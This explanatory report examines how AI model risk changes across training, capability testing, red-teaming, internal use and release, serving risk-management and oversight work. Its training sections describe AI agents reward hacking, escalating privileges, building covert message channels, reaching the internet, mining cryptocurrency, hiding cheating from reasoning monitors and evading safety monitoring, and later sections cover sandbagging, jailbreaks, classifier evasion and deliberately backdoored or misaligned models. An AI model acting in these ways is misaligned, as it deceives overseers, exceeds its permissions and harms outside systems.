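# Risk across the lifecycle of AI models: evaluation, red-teaming and deployment

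## What makes a model's risk change from phase to phase

A general-purpose AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a developer such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic adjusts by computer until the model can hold a conversation, write software or operate other programs. To use the weights, people build a system around them by adding instructions, tools, filters and an interface. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access. One model can be used in many systems with different risks, as RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, points out, so the risk can change even when the weights do not.

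Much of the change in a model's risk comes from the configuration it runs in, meaning the instructions it has, how long it may work, and which safeguards are on. Safeguards are measures that keep a model from causing harm. They include training it to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring, limits on access, a system prompt (standing instructions given to the model before the user's first message), and classifiers (separate models that read inputs, outputs or actions and flag or block dangerous ones).

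### The phases in order

Developers take every large model through roughly the same phases, in a loose order: training, capability testing, red-teaming, internal use, release, and use after release. They alternate between further training and testing until the results satisfy them, and staff often start working with a model before testing is finished.

Training starts with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict an enormous collection of text, images and other data. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A research team controls the run and uses the model's output only to calculate its errors. In a later phase, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as fixing faulty code, and a scoring program rewards the good attempts. The model now takes actions, such as running commands and editing files, normally in a sandbox,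 which is an isolated environment meant to keep those actions from reaching other systems.

A capability evaluation tests the most a model can do, for example in finding and exploiting software flaws. Specialists from the developer or from outside have access to the model and set the problems it works on. They try to draw out its full ability with better prompts, tools, computing time or further training, a process called elicitation. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for the most advanced models, calls for elicitation that at least matches what the relevant attackers could manage. Testers often use a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones, because refusals would hide the ability they want to measure.

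Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a model or its safeguards, as a hostile user would, to find how it can cause harm. A capability test establishes whether the model can write a working attack on a bank's software, while a red team tries to find out whether a stranger could get the finished product to write one.

In internal use, employees of the company that made the model use it for real work, such as research, coding and running other models. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, confine the related term "internal deployment" to systems that only the developer can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) rejects that limit, because a model that the public can also use may be doing privileged work inside the company. The wider meaning is more useful because the danger comes from the model's access inside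 the company, which a public launch does not remove. The period of internal use before launch can also be long. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, put it at roughly six months for GPT-4 and at six weeks or more for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking ability that Anthropic announced in April 2026.

A developer can release a model in several ways. In a restricted release, only selected outside users get access. In a general release, anyone can use the model, but it runs on the developer's computers, so the developer still sees the traffic and can cut it off. In an open-weights release, the developer publishes the model's parameters, and anyone can run and alter the model. Use after release lasts as long as people keep running the model. They build products on it and connect it to their own files and accounts,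 and some look for ways around the safeguards. If the model is hosted, the developer monitors, repairs and updates it during this time.

### Affordances and four other factors

Many of the terms used to compare these settings come from Apollo Research, a London organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, published in November 2023 by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, centres its scheme for auditing AI on a model's affordances, which are the tools, networks, credentials and people it can act on in a given setting.

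The scheme separates three senses of "what a model can do". Absolute capabilities are everything it could do in any environment. Contextual capabilities are what it can do right now, with the affordances it has. Reachable capabilities also include what it could do with affordances it can obtain from its current environment. For example, a model that is bad at adding six-digit numbers but can browse the web can find a calculator, so six-digit addition is a reachable capability. A model confined to a single terminal has few contextual capabilities, but if it is capable enough, it may manipulate the researcher at the other end into connecting it to the internet. A sandbox that is adequate for a weak model may therefore not contain a strong one.

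Sharkey and colleagues argued that the line between training and deployment matters for risk only because it reflects, imperfectly, a model's affordances. A model that learns online from live exchanges with people, for example, is still in training but already affects the world. They recommended an audit whenever someone proposes to widen a model's affordances, whatever the phase is called.

Apollo's later *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) splits the idea further, into the deployment context (where the model works and on what), the model's affordances, and its permissions. An email account, for example, is an affordance that lets a model write to people, while the ability to create cloud accounts and manage credentials lets it give itself more computing power or higher privileges. Permissions limit what the model may do with such access, for instance by allowing it to read a social media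 site but not post there. How well a permission works depends on how it is enforced, and one stated only in a prompt is weaker than one enforced by withholding a password. The playbook mentions an AI system that deleted an entire database after being told not to modify the code.

Sharkey and colleagues counted guardrails and the extent of a model's distribution among the things that determine its affordances. Treating them separately helps because they often affect risk in opposite directions. On the day of a release, for example, the developer adds users, which raises risk, and guardrails, which lower it. This gives five factors: the model's ability, its other affordances, its guardrails, the extent of its distribution, and the chance of noticing and repairing harm. The European Commission's list of sources of risk is similar. It includes capabilities, access to tools, guardrails that attackers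 can remove, the number of users and the motivation of malicious actors.

What a model can do depends on its weights and on how fully its configuration uses them. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that capabilities vary with context, prompting and connected tools. A model might fail at a cyberattack in a plain chat window but complete it when given a debugger and a night of computing time.

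A model's dangerous abilities also don't always lead to harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Yet a laboratory trial with 153 participants found that mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether people completed the multistage work. Hacking requires no laboratory work because it is done entirely on computers, so the risk from a model that is good at it depends heavily on the model's affordances.

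Safeguards differ between phases. The public version of a model refuses many requests and runs with safety classifiers, but researchers and testers often run the model without either. When models under test at OpenAI broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI's production guardrails would have identified the behaviour as unsafe, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

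The fourth factor is who can use the model and how many people that includes, which can vary separately. CSIS compares an actor's existing money, skill and equipment to a ladder with missing rungs, some of which AI can supply. A novice lacks most of the rungs and a state programme lacks very few, so the same model leaves them with different capabilities. An employee of the developer already has credentials and inside knowledge, but the company knows who they are. If ten million strangers can use the model, most of them start with far less, but nobody has vetted them.

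A developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours, which stops it from causing more harm but doesn't reverse harm already done, such as the copying of a customer database. Once other people have the weights, the developer can no longer stop the model from being used.

### One model in five settings

Suppose a model can find unknown flaws in common software and write working attacks on them. The table rates how much each factor adds to the danger in five typical settings. The ratings are judgements about ordinary practice, and several could be a step lower for a careful developer or a step higher for a careless one.

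| Factor | Training sandbox | Capability test | Internal use | General release | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability drawn out | Medium: still rising between measurements | High: testers push for the maximum | High: good tools, long runs | Medium: developer can cap tools and running time | High: holders can train it further |
| Affordances | Low: practice machines behind a wall | Medium: attack tools and targets behind a wall | High: company code, credentials, other models | Medium: whatever users connect | Medium: whatever holders connect |
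| Safeguards | High: few in place yet | High: off on purpose | Medium: reduced for staff | Low: refusals, classifiers, monitoring | High: holders can strip them out |
| Users | Low: a research team | Low: a test team | Medium: many employees, known by name | High: millions of strangers | High: anyone, with no account |
| Noticing and undoing harm | Medium: logs too long for people to read | Low while the wall holds: short runs, close watch | Medium: logs, but no outside eyes | Medium: outsiders report faults, developer can withdraw access | High: no central logs, no recall |

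No column has the lowest rating in every row. The training sandbox has the lowest rating on affordances, and the general release has the lowest on safeguards, where the sandbox's rating is high. Open weights have the highest rating, alone or tied, on everything except affordances. Internal use is rated higher there because the model can have access to the developer's passwords, which people who download the weights don't get.

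Adding up the ratings would be misleading. The capability test looks moderate on average, with two low ratings, but it combines maximum ability with no safeguards and a supply of attack tools, so its safety depends almost entirely on the sandbox. If the sandbox fails, the model's affordances expand to whatever the internet offers, and no other protections are in place to compensate. A general release has several layers of protection, each imperfect. A failure in one layer is more likely because so many people are trying to get past them, but it is usually less complete.

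### Whether the danger begins at release

Most products pose little risk to the public until customers use them. A carmaker, for example, can crash-test a prototype in a locked hall before anyone buys the model. Kwon and Casper find the same pattern in the American and European AI rules of 2025, which took from product regulation the assumptions that deployment follows development, that risks emerge from external use, and that duties begin when a product enters the market. Many developers' own safety policies also centred on tests before the public launch.

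In January 2025 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that testing a model just before launch is too late for three dangers. Thieves may steal the weights. Employees may misuse the model for ideological or practical reasons. And the model may pursue goals that nobody intended, during training or internal use, for instance by sabotaging research, copying its own weights out of the company or winning human supporters. METR called for tests for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest. It also called for forecasts of a model's abilities before training, secure storage of weights, internal monitoring and more openness about models that the public has never seen.

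Phases differ in how easily a developer can reverse their risks. If a company stops using a model internally, the risks of that use stop, and if it takes a model offline, outsiders can no longer misuse it through the company's service. But a trained model can still be stolen even if nobody ever runs it again. METR therefore called training much less reversible than internal use or public deployment. This is true when the model stays on the developer's servers, but releasing open weights is at least as hard to reverse as training.

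The three dangers do not contribute equally to the difference in risk between phases. Theft is a reason to secure weights from the moment they exist, but it hardly makes internal use riskier than release. Delaney and colleagues judge that the weights of an internally used model are probably no easier to steal than those of a public one, and possibly harder. Misuse by employees is more specific to the early phases, since it takes only one person with a helpful-only model. Unintended action was the most speculative of the three dangers in January 2025 and has since gained the most support. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the July break-in mainly to a research model that only OpenAI staff could use. Proposals for oversight have also moved closer to METR's position. *Frontier AI Auditing* asks auditors to cover internal deployment and security as well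 as public products, and Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes that outsiders examine the training run itself.

METR acknowledged that testing before launch prevents many harms and is probably necessary. A strong reason to keep much of the attention on release is that only release puts a model in front of millions of people, some of them determined attackers. Criminals already use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks, and underground markets sell ready-made AI tools to less skilled attackers, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

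Releasing a model widely raises its risk because more people can attack it. In a hypothetical but plausible case, a safeguard stops all but one in 10,000 attacks. A red team of 20 people who make 50 attempts each has about a 90% chance of finding no gap in 1,000 attempts. If the model is then released to ten million people, and one in 10,000 of them is hostile and just as persistent, 1,000 attackers will make 50,000 attempts, of which about five can be expected to succeed. Any attacker who succeeds can publish the method.

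The sum depends on the number of attempts, though, and not all attempts come from people. If an agent inside the company takes 100,000 actions a day and one in a million is harmful, it will cause its first harm after ten days on average, even without an attacker. A training run with thousands of copies of the model working in parallel could cause harm within hours.

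## Training a model

Reinforcement learning on computer tasks gives a model tools before anyone has measured what it can do with them. For each attempt, the model gets a separate sandboxed computer, a task description and a time limit. A program then scores the attempt, often by running tests on the code the model wrote. Developers call the task, computer and scoring program together an environment.

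At OpenAI, these computers had a command line, a browser and a way to install software, the company said after the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI intended some of them to run without internet access, but many shared one internal package service and one login to it. A model in training can therefore have more ways to act than the word "sandbox" suggests. Its capabilities also keep changing, so a test from last week may describe a weaker model than the one now running.

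*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical paper from the Chinese technology group Alibaba, describes an incident during the training of ROME, an agent for software work. (An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools.) A firewall raised alarms about traffic from the training servers. Some of the traffic probed Alibaba's internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside intruder, but the alarms recurred in later runs, and their times matched episodes in which the agent was running code. In one episode the agent had opened a remote-access connection to a computer outside the company. It had also diverted processors from training to mining, although none of its tasks required either action.

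The ROME case shows that a model can do such things during training, and that the first sign may come from network security rather than from the training data. The cause is less clear. The tasks did not require mining, and the paper calls it a side effect of tool use under reinforcement learning but does not trace it to any reward. OpenAI and Anthropic have better documented the link between rewards and unwanted behavior.

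### How a flawed task becomes a habit

On 8 May 2026 an OpenAI agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on files in Google Drive. The agent had no internet access, which made the task unintentionally impossible. It kept working for a long time and tried to get online through the shared package service. It failed but left a file behind. Four days later an agent in another run, which lacked a protein database file, reasoned that other agents might have it and left a note in the same service asking for it. Other agents found notes like this and began to write their own. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet.

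A model learns to repeat a trick only if training rewards it, and OpenAI found cases where it did. One agent had to rebuild a software library by comparing its own version's outputs with those of a hidden original. It found a way to read the original, copied it and was rewarded. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time stamp, but the interface had no function for setting one. The agent searched its machine, gained administrator rights and changed the time directly. OpenAI includes this among the cases that training rewarded.

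Models are especially likely to learn such tricks from impossible tasks. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts each task many times, and training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that scored above the group's average. Suppose that in 64 attempts at a solvable task, 32 succeed honestly, one succeeds by cheating and 31 fail. If a success scores 1 and a failure 0, the average is 33/64, or about 0.52, and each success scores 0.48 above it. In total, training reinforces honest work 32 times as much as cheating. If the task is impossible, and one attempt cheats while 63 fail, the average is 1/64 and the cheat scores 0.98 above it. There are no honest successes to reinforce, so the model can learn only to cheat from this task. Some versions of the method also divide by the spread of the scores, which makes the lone cheat count about eight times as much as a single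 success on the solvable task.

OpenAI has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, which would limit the problem if models learned only those particular tricks. But what a model learns can be more general. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that, during training, Claude Mythos Preview began to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that had never mentioned one. The model had carried the behaviour over from other tasks that did mention a reviewer.

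Researchers at OpenAI use the term "reward-seeking" for a broader form of this, in which the model represents its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. They report that partly trained versions of several leading models reason about the grader without special prompting. A model that has learned to do this can cheat on tasks it has never seen.

OpenAI suspects that its agents' message board also came from a useful skill applied in the wrong place. It had trained models to work in teams through an official collaboration tool, where sharing information helps. In rare cases, agents improvised their own channels when the tool was switched off, and training reinforced this behavior too.

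### Rising rates in a training run

After the break-in, OpenAI reviewed millions of past attempts, including the reasoning that models write out before they act. Cheating had risen over the training runs that contributed to the incident, mostly in the mild form of finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. Out-of-bounds probing of the infrastructure also rose during one of these runs. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, so anyone tracking only the total could have missed a sharp rise in the serious kind, such as passing on data that agents were not supposed to share.

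These trends don't prove that the rewards caused the increase, because a model also becomes more capable during training, and a more capable model finds more openings even if it is no more inclined to look for them. However, OpenAI can point to individual attempts in which probing earned a reward. Either way, the model is more dangerous at the end of the run than at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. If the framework works in large production runs, developers could look for the cause directly.

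### Anthropic's rollback and freeze

In February 2026 Anthropic undid three days of training on Mythos Preview. The model had learned to write to imaginary reviewers, and to add excessive caveats because they earned a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved during training, from before the model had learned these habits. It then changed the training environments so that the model would not learn them again.

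By spring Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. Automated review flagged the suspicious ones, but a person had to decide each case, and the backlog grew. Anthropic also discovered that a fraction of its runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning. In April it froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month, rebuilt the software behind them and required every repaired environment to pass a new review.

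During the freeze, Anthropic flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix. That figure includes broken and misconfigured tasks, so the share open to cheating was smaller. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

### A model trained on 80 flawed environments

To find out how a model would turn out without such filtering, Anthropic deliberately trained an Opus-class model, one of the larger sizes in its Claude family, on 80 real environments that were open to cheating. For each environment, either monitoring had caught a model cheating in a real training run or a quality review had found that cheating was possible.

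Anthropic then tested the model in simulated scenarios, some of which drew on the Hugging Face break-in and on an incident during tests at the UK AI Security Institute. Another language model made up the response to every command, so no real system was at risk. The trained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated systems, both internal and external. It would also tamper with its own reward function and give advice on building biological weapons if that would satisfy a grader. In some tests it repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so it could cheat on a task.

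Anthropic ran the same cybersecurity simulations on the model from before this training and on several of its public models. None misbehaved to the same degree. This is better evidence of cause than OpenAI's trends, because Anthropic changed the training deliberately and could compare the model before and after.

All 80 environments in the experiment were flawed, compared with roughly a tenth of the production mix, so the result can't show how much harm a small share of flawed environments does. The before-and-after comparison also mixes the effect of the flaws with the effect of more reinforcement learning. An equally long run on repaired versions of the same environments would separate the two. A model may also behave differently on a real network than on one simulated by a language model.

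Anthropic credits its clean-up with much of the improvement in its production models' behaviour, which is plausible but goes beyond what the experiment tested. It does not regard cheating in training as the only cause of misbehaviour. In a later assessment of four incidents in which Claude models reached real systems during cyber tests, Anthropic found no single root cause for the models' tendency to explain away evidence that a target was real. The tendency appeared in training runs but did not become more common as they went on, which suggests that the environments were not directly rewarding it. Adding more environments that train good conduct reduced the tendency.

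Experiments outside the large companies have produced weaker effects. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes attempts to train open models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to cheat on coding tasks. The models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers told them to look for ways to do it. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute, follows up an earlier Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated settings. As its title indicates, it found some of this wider misbehaviour outside a company's production training. A likely reason for the weaker effects is that a model has to be able to find ways to cheat before training can reward it for using them. If so, experiments on small models will understate the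 problem in large ones.

### Penalties that teach a model to hide its cheating

The obvious remedy is to catch cheating and penalise it. *CoT Monitoring*, an earlier OpenAI paper, found that reading a model's written reasoning, or "chain of thought", can be far more effective at catching reward hacking than watching actions and outputs alone. The monitor can even be a weaker model than the one it watches. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites a benchmark in which 72% of cheating episodes came with an explicit rationale in the reasoning.

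Penalizing a model's written reasoning can destroy this source of evidence. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how this happened at Google, where a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives measurements from a small training run that was not part of any production model, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main passage. Over the run, solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, while hacking-related words in the reasoning became 61% less common. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

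Suppose the model had committed 1,000 hacks in a given period at the start, and that the 26% rise applies to the hacks themselves. Its reasoning would have included mentions of 888 hacks, leaving 112 unmentioned. At the end, it would have committed 1,260 hacks, with about 801 mentioned and 459 unmentioned. A developer who counted only the hacks mentioned in the reasoning would have seen a 10% fall while the true number rose by 26%.

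When Google hid the reasoning from the grader in a comparable run, the model mentioned its hacks at about the same rate throughout. This supports Google's explanation that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning its hacks in the other run, though two small runs can't show how strong the effect would be in a full-size model.

Anthropic has accidentally trained against its models' chain of thought (CoT), the reasoning they write out, several times, and Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticises it for this. Redwood, a research group that works on controlling AI systems, adds that Anthropic's safety case does not depend much on readable reasoning, and that the lapses are little evidence about its safety work in general. It credits OpenAI with apparently avoiding the problem. This helped in 2026, when OpenAI's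 agents wrote explicitly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the automated graders, which made it much easier to reconstruct how this behaviour had developed.

### What a developer can check, and what it costs

Developers review tasks before the training run. The most basic check is that a person or program can solve the task by permitted means. ROME's developers ran a known solution for each programming task and had an independent model look for ways to pass the tests without doing the task. They also put recorded attempts through rule-based filters, an AI judge, a replay in a sandbox and spot checks by human experts. Computers do most of this work, and deciding the doubtful cases takes the most labor. If a developer has 10,000 environments and flags 10% of them, and each flag takes two hours to settle, that is 2,000 hours, or about a year of one person's work. Settling flags carelessly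 leads to wrong dismissals like those Anthropic found. Review also can't catch everything, because a solvable task becomes impossible if a service it needs breaks down after the review.

For that reason the developer also has to monitor the training run. OpenAI is extending its monitoring of written reasoning across reinforcement learning for its most capable models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Anthropic began to assess alignment during training with its Claude 4 models. Monitoring takes staff attention and computing time, since a second model has to read what the first one produces. In a run with a million attempts a day, a monitor that wrongly flags one in 1,000 produces 1,000 false alarms a day, so the developer can wake staff only for the most serious alerts.

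Training must also not teach the model to fool the monitor. Anthropic built a classifier for its cyber tests to catch escape attempts, block them, end the task and alert a person. For training, it changed the design so that the model would have no incentive to evade the classifier. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it set this up, and at the end of August some still needed manual review or a better classifier.

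Monitoring helps only if someone acts on it. An internal team at OpenAI noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access around 26 May, weeks before the break-in. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some of the early signals could have triggered a response sooner. It now expects its teams to pause the activity behind a severe alert if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also setting thresholds to separate behaviour that requires immediate containment from behaviour it can correct later in the run or before the next one. These thresholds need to count severe cases separately, because the number of serious messages rose while the total stayed flat.

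A pause leaves chips idle and delays the launch, and a rollback also discards finished training. On 20,000 chips at two dollars an hour each, three days of training cost about $2.9 million. If the developer discovers an unwanted habit only after 30 days, restarting from the beginning costs ten times as much. Anthropic, for example, did not detect Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to reward hack until late in training. Frequent checkpoints and early measurements cost much less, but a rollback helps little unless the developer also fixes the tasks that taught the model the habit.

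Isolating the training machines limits the damage when other checks fail. Anthropic has set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two separate network barriers, and it is restricting or replacing shared services that could let code bypass them. This work takes a lot of staff time. As part of a wider security effort that began in April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and paused most new product features.

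Isolation also makes some tasks harder or impossible, because many programming jobs involve downloading packages or looking something up. The spreadsheet task of 8 May was impossible because the agent had no internet access. A developer who closes off the network therefore has to remove or repair every task that relied on it, or the model will have more reasons to try to get around the isolation.

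## Choosing how far to push a capability test

A capability test can show that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks one. If a model breaks into a practice server, it can break into servers of that kind. If it fails, the cause may be a poor prompt, a missing tool, a refusal or a short time limit. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) therefore treat test results as lower bounds on a model's abilities in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. Testers try to push the bound as high as they can, because people who later misuse the model may have more time and better ideas.

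When researchers ran GPT-4 Turbo on CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for hacking skills, it exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory flaw. Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and manages its steps. The model exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them over several attempts. Testers call such a shortfall under-elicitation. A company with a safety limit of 50% would have approved the model on the first result, even though the same weights could exceed that limit with better scaffolding. Sometimes the whole field misses an ability. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) notes that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed how much better it performed when prompted to reason step by step.

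Passing a weak test is poor evidence of safety. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has some dangerous ability. A clean result on a test that would find the ability nine times out of ten lowers that chance to about 1%. If the test would find it only two times out of ten, a clean result lowers the chance to about 8%. Treating both results alike can be dangerous. Mckernon and Shovelain (2023), in *Improving the safety of AI evals*, warn that companies may deploy a certified model with fewer precautions than they would take with an uncertified one, so a lax certificate could leave the public worse off than no certificate.

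How hard testers need to push depends on the danger. For misuse, they only have to outdo the people who will attack the model. Barnett and Thiergart think testers can probably outdo amateurs but perhaps not a state, and if the weights leak, attackers can work on the model as freely as the testers did. A model that acts on its own is harder to assess, because it might use abilities that no tester drew out. It might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Further training can counter sandbagging where people can supply correct answers, but they can't supply examples of an attack that no human has discovered.

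### Five configurations

A developer can test a model exactly as customers will get it, with its protections removed one at a time, or after training it to be more harmful.

| Configuration | What it reveals | Danger it creates | When it is worth it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model as sold | What an ordinary user can get | Little beyond that of the release itself | Before every release and after every change to the safeguards |
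| Classifiers off | What a user gets after slipping past the filters | Anyone with the test account has an unfiltered model | When the case for release depends on the filters |
| Helpful-only | Ability that refusals hide | The model will help a thief or a rogue employee | When refusals lower the score, or ability is near a threshold |
| Fine-tuned for harm | What a skilled attacker could make of the weights | A model worse than the one on sale, plus the data and methods behind it | Before an open-weights release, or when theft is a serious prospect |
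| Deliberately misaligned | Whether monitoring and audits catch a bad model | A model that may do harm unprompted | When a detector needs a known bad case and a small model will do |

A released model's score can badly understate what the model is capable of. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested gpt-oss, an OpenAI model with open weights, on written questions about biological threats. The released version scored zero because it refused to answer. After training that removed the refusals and improved its knowledge of biology, it beat the human expert baseline. On hacking tasks, by contrast, OpenAI's hosted model o3 refused only 0.7% of the time, so the researchers tested the production version, since removing so few refusals could hardly have changed the result. A developer can therefore count refusals first and build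 a helpful-only version only if there are enough to affect the score.

Evaluators in some fields routinely turn off the classifiers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) calls it standard to run cyber tests without the safeguards that ship with released models. Testing with the classifiers both on and off shows how much a model's safety depends on them. If a model completes 60% of a set of harmful tasks with the classifiers off and 2% with them on, nearly all of its safety comes from the classifiers, and one published trick for evading them could undo it.

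A helpful-only version also stands in for a determined user. OpenAI used a helpful-only version of o3 to estimate what people could get by jailbreaking the model, which means tricking it past its refusals, or by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. This gives testers an advantage over attackers, who have to get around the refusals. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this advantage depends on security. If someone steals the helpful-only weights, they get a dangerous tool, and the developer can no longer argue that its testers had better access than any attacker.

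### The worst-case version of gpt-oss

OpenAI released the gpt-oss models with open weights in August 2025. Outsiders can retrain such models, so testing only the published versions would have missed much of the risk. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) therefore examines whether an attacker could raise the larger model to "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking. OpenAI defines High capability in biology as giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

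Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of at most several million dollars, who could not build such a model from scratch. They then played the attacker, using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods. They trained one version to stop refusing, and others to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking.

The biology version improved substantially, mostly because it no longer refused and had learned to use a web browser better. It still scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and it led by only one point on that test. In tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit organisation, it did about as well as o3. The hacking version barely improved. After training on 264 practice puzzles, it scored slightly higher on the professional-level ones, but within the margin of error, and it solved none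 of the simulated networks without hints. It failed mostly because it managed its time badly, mishandled tools and abandoned promising approaches too soon, problems that are not specific to hacking.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached High capability in either field. OpenAI released the ordinary model, withheld the adversarial versions and described the training only in outline. METR reviewed the method and published a summary in October 2025.

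The result is good evidence about gpt-oss, since few attackers could match OpenAI's training methods, but it isn't an upper bound on what an attacker could achieve. The training sets were small, the tools were basic, and the team did not add back the dangerous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of pre-training. An attacker with no launch date to meet could also spend longer on the work. The hacking result may not carry over to newer models. If gpt-oss was held back by a general difficulty with long tasks, the same training could do more for a model that handles them well. According to CSIS, the UK AI Security Institute found in May 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models can complete alone was doubling every few months.

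OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with other open models and found that, on most biology tests, one of them already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. This comparison measures marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what is already available. Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on marginal risk alone and consider it important to look at a model's absolute risk as well. If ten releases in a row each beat the best existing model by three points, each increase may seem small, but together they raise the best score by 30 points.

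### Models that developers make misaligned on purpose

Unlike the other configurations, a deliberately misaligned model mainly helps developers check their own defences. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists several such projects. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), researchers trained models to act maliciously in secret and found that some of the deception survived safety training. In March 2025, another team gave a model a hidden objective to study audits. AuditBench, which followed a year later, has 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours.

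Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) used the same approach to check Anthropic's pre-release audit. They trained three models to sabotage the company, but not to conceal the sabotage. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three and did not flag either of two harmless models. This is encouraging, but an audit that catches only half of all saboteurs would find three out of three one time in eight. The result also doesn't show how well the audit would work on a model that hides its intentions.

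In October 2026 Anthropic tested a different defence, the screening of training data. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, had a Claude model write training data that would misalign a small research model but get past a monitor similar to Anthropic's production monitors. They wanted to find out whether AI could do some of the work of human red-teamers, who can try only so many ideas. Claude could practise against the monitor, and after enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play.

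The set-up favoured the attacker, because few outsiders who plant bad data on the web could practise against a company's private monitor, and screening is only one of several defences. The threat is less remote inside Anthropic, which already uses Claude models to generate training data for their successors. Balcells Obeso and colleagues limited the danger by using a small model and never deploying the results. They suggest using the examples to improve future monitors, which would justify making them. But the examples would also help anyone trying to corrupt a model, so they need protection even after the experiment ends.

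What a misaligned model can do depends heavily on its tools. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, the researcher Owain Evans describes a model that became broadly misaligned after learning to cheat on coding tasks. Anthropic had it work on a real codebase for safety research, and it attempted sabotage. Simulated systems, like those in the experiment with 80 flawed environments, are safer but may be less convincing to both researchers and the model. A real codebase is worth the risk only if researchers cannot answer their question with a simulated one, and even then a disposable copy is usually enough.

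### Internet access and working time

Testers can add internet access to any of the five configurations to see whether a model can find missing facts, rent a server or recruit a person to help. The benefit varies by field. OpenAI had found that browsing substantially improved results in biology, but in the gpt-oss hacking tests the model made no attempt to browse 74% of the time, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time.

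An online model can also look up the answers. For the hacking puzzles, OpenAI had o3 list the websites that held solutions, then blocked all of them and most pages containing a puzzle's name or answer. The researchers saw no cheating. But such a block list protects only the score, because a model can still reach other people's computers through any site not on the list. In the incidents that Anthropic assessed in 2026, the testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the models were online. A live connection is worth the risk when the test measures the ability to use the internet. For most other tests, saved copies of manuals and software packages are enough.

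More working time can mean one long run or many attempts at the same task. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level hacking puzzles at least once. An attacker searching public code for flaws on a private computer might be able to make that many attempts. Someone trying to stay unnoticed on a company's live network probably couldn't, because every failed attempt may raise an alarm. On multiple-choice biology questions, taking a majority vote across many copies of the model did not improve results.

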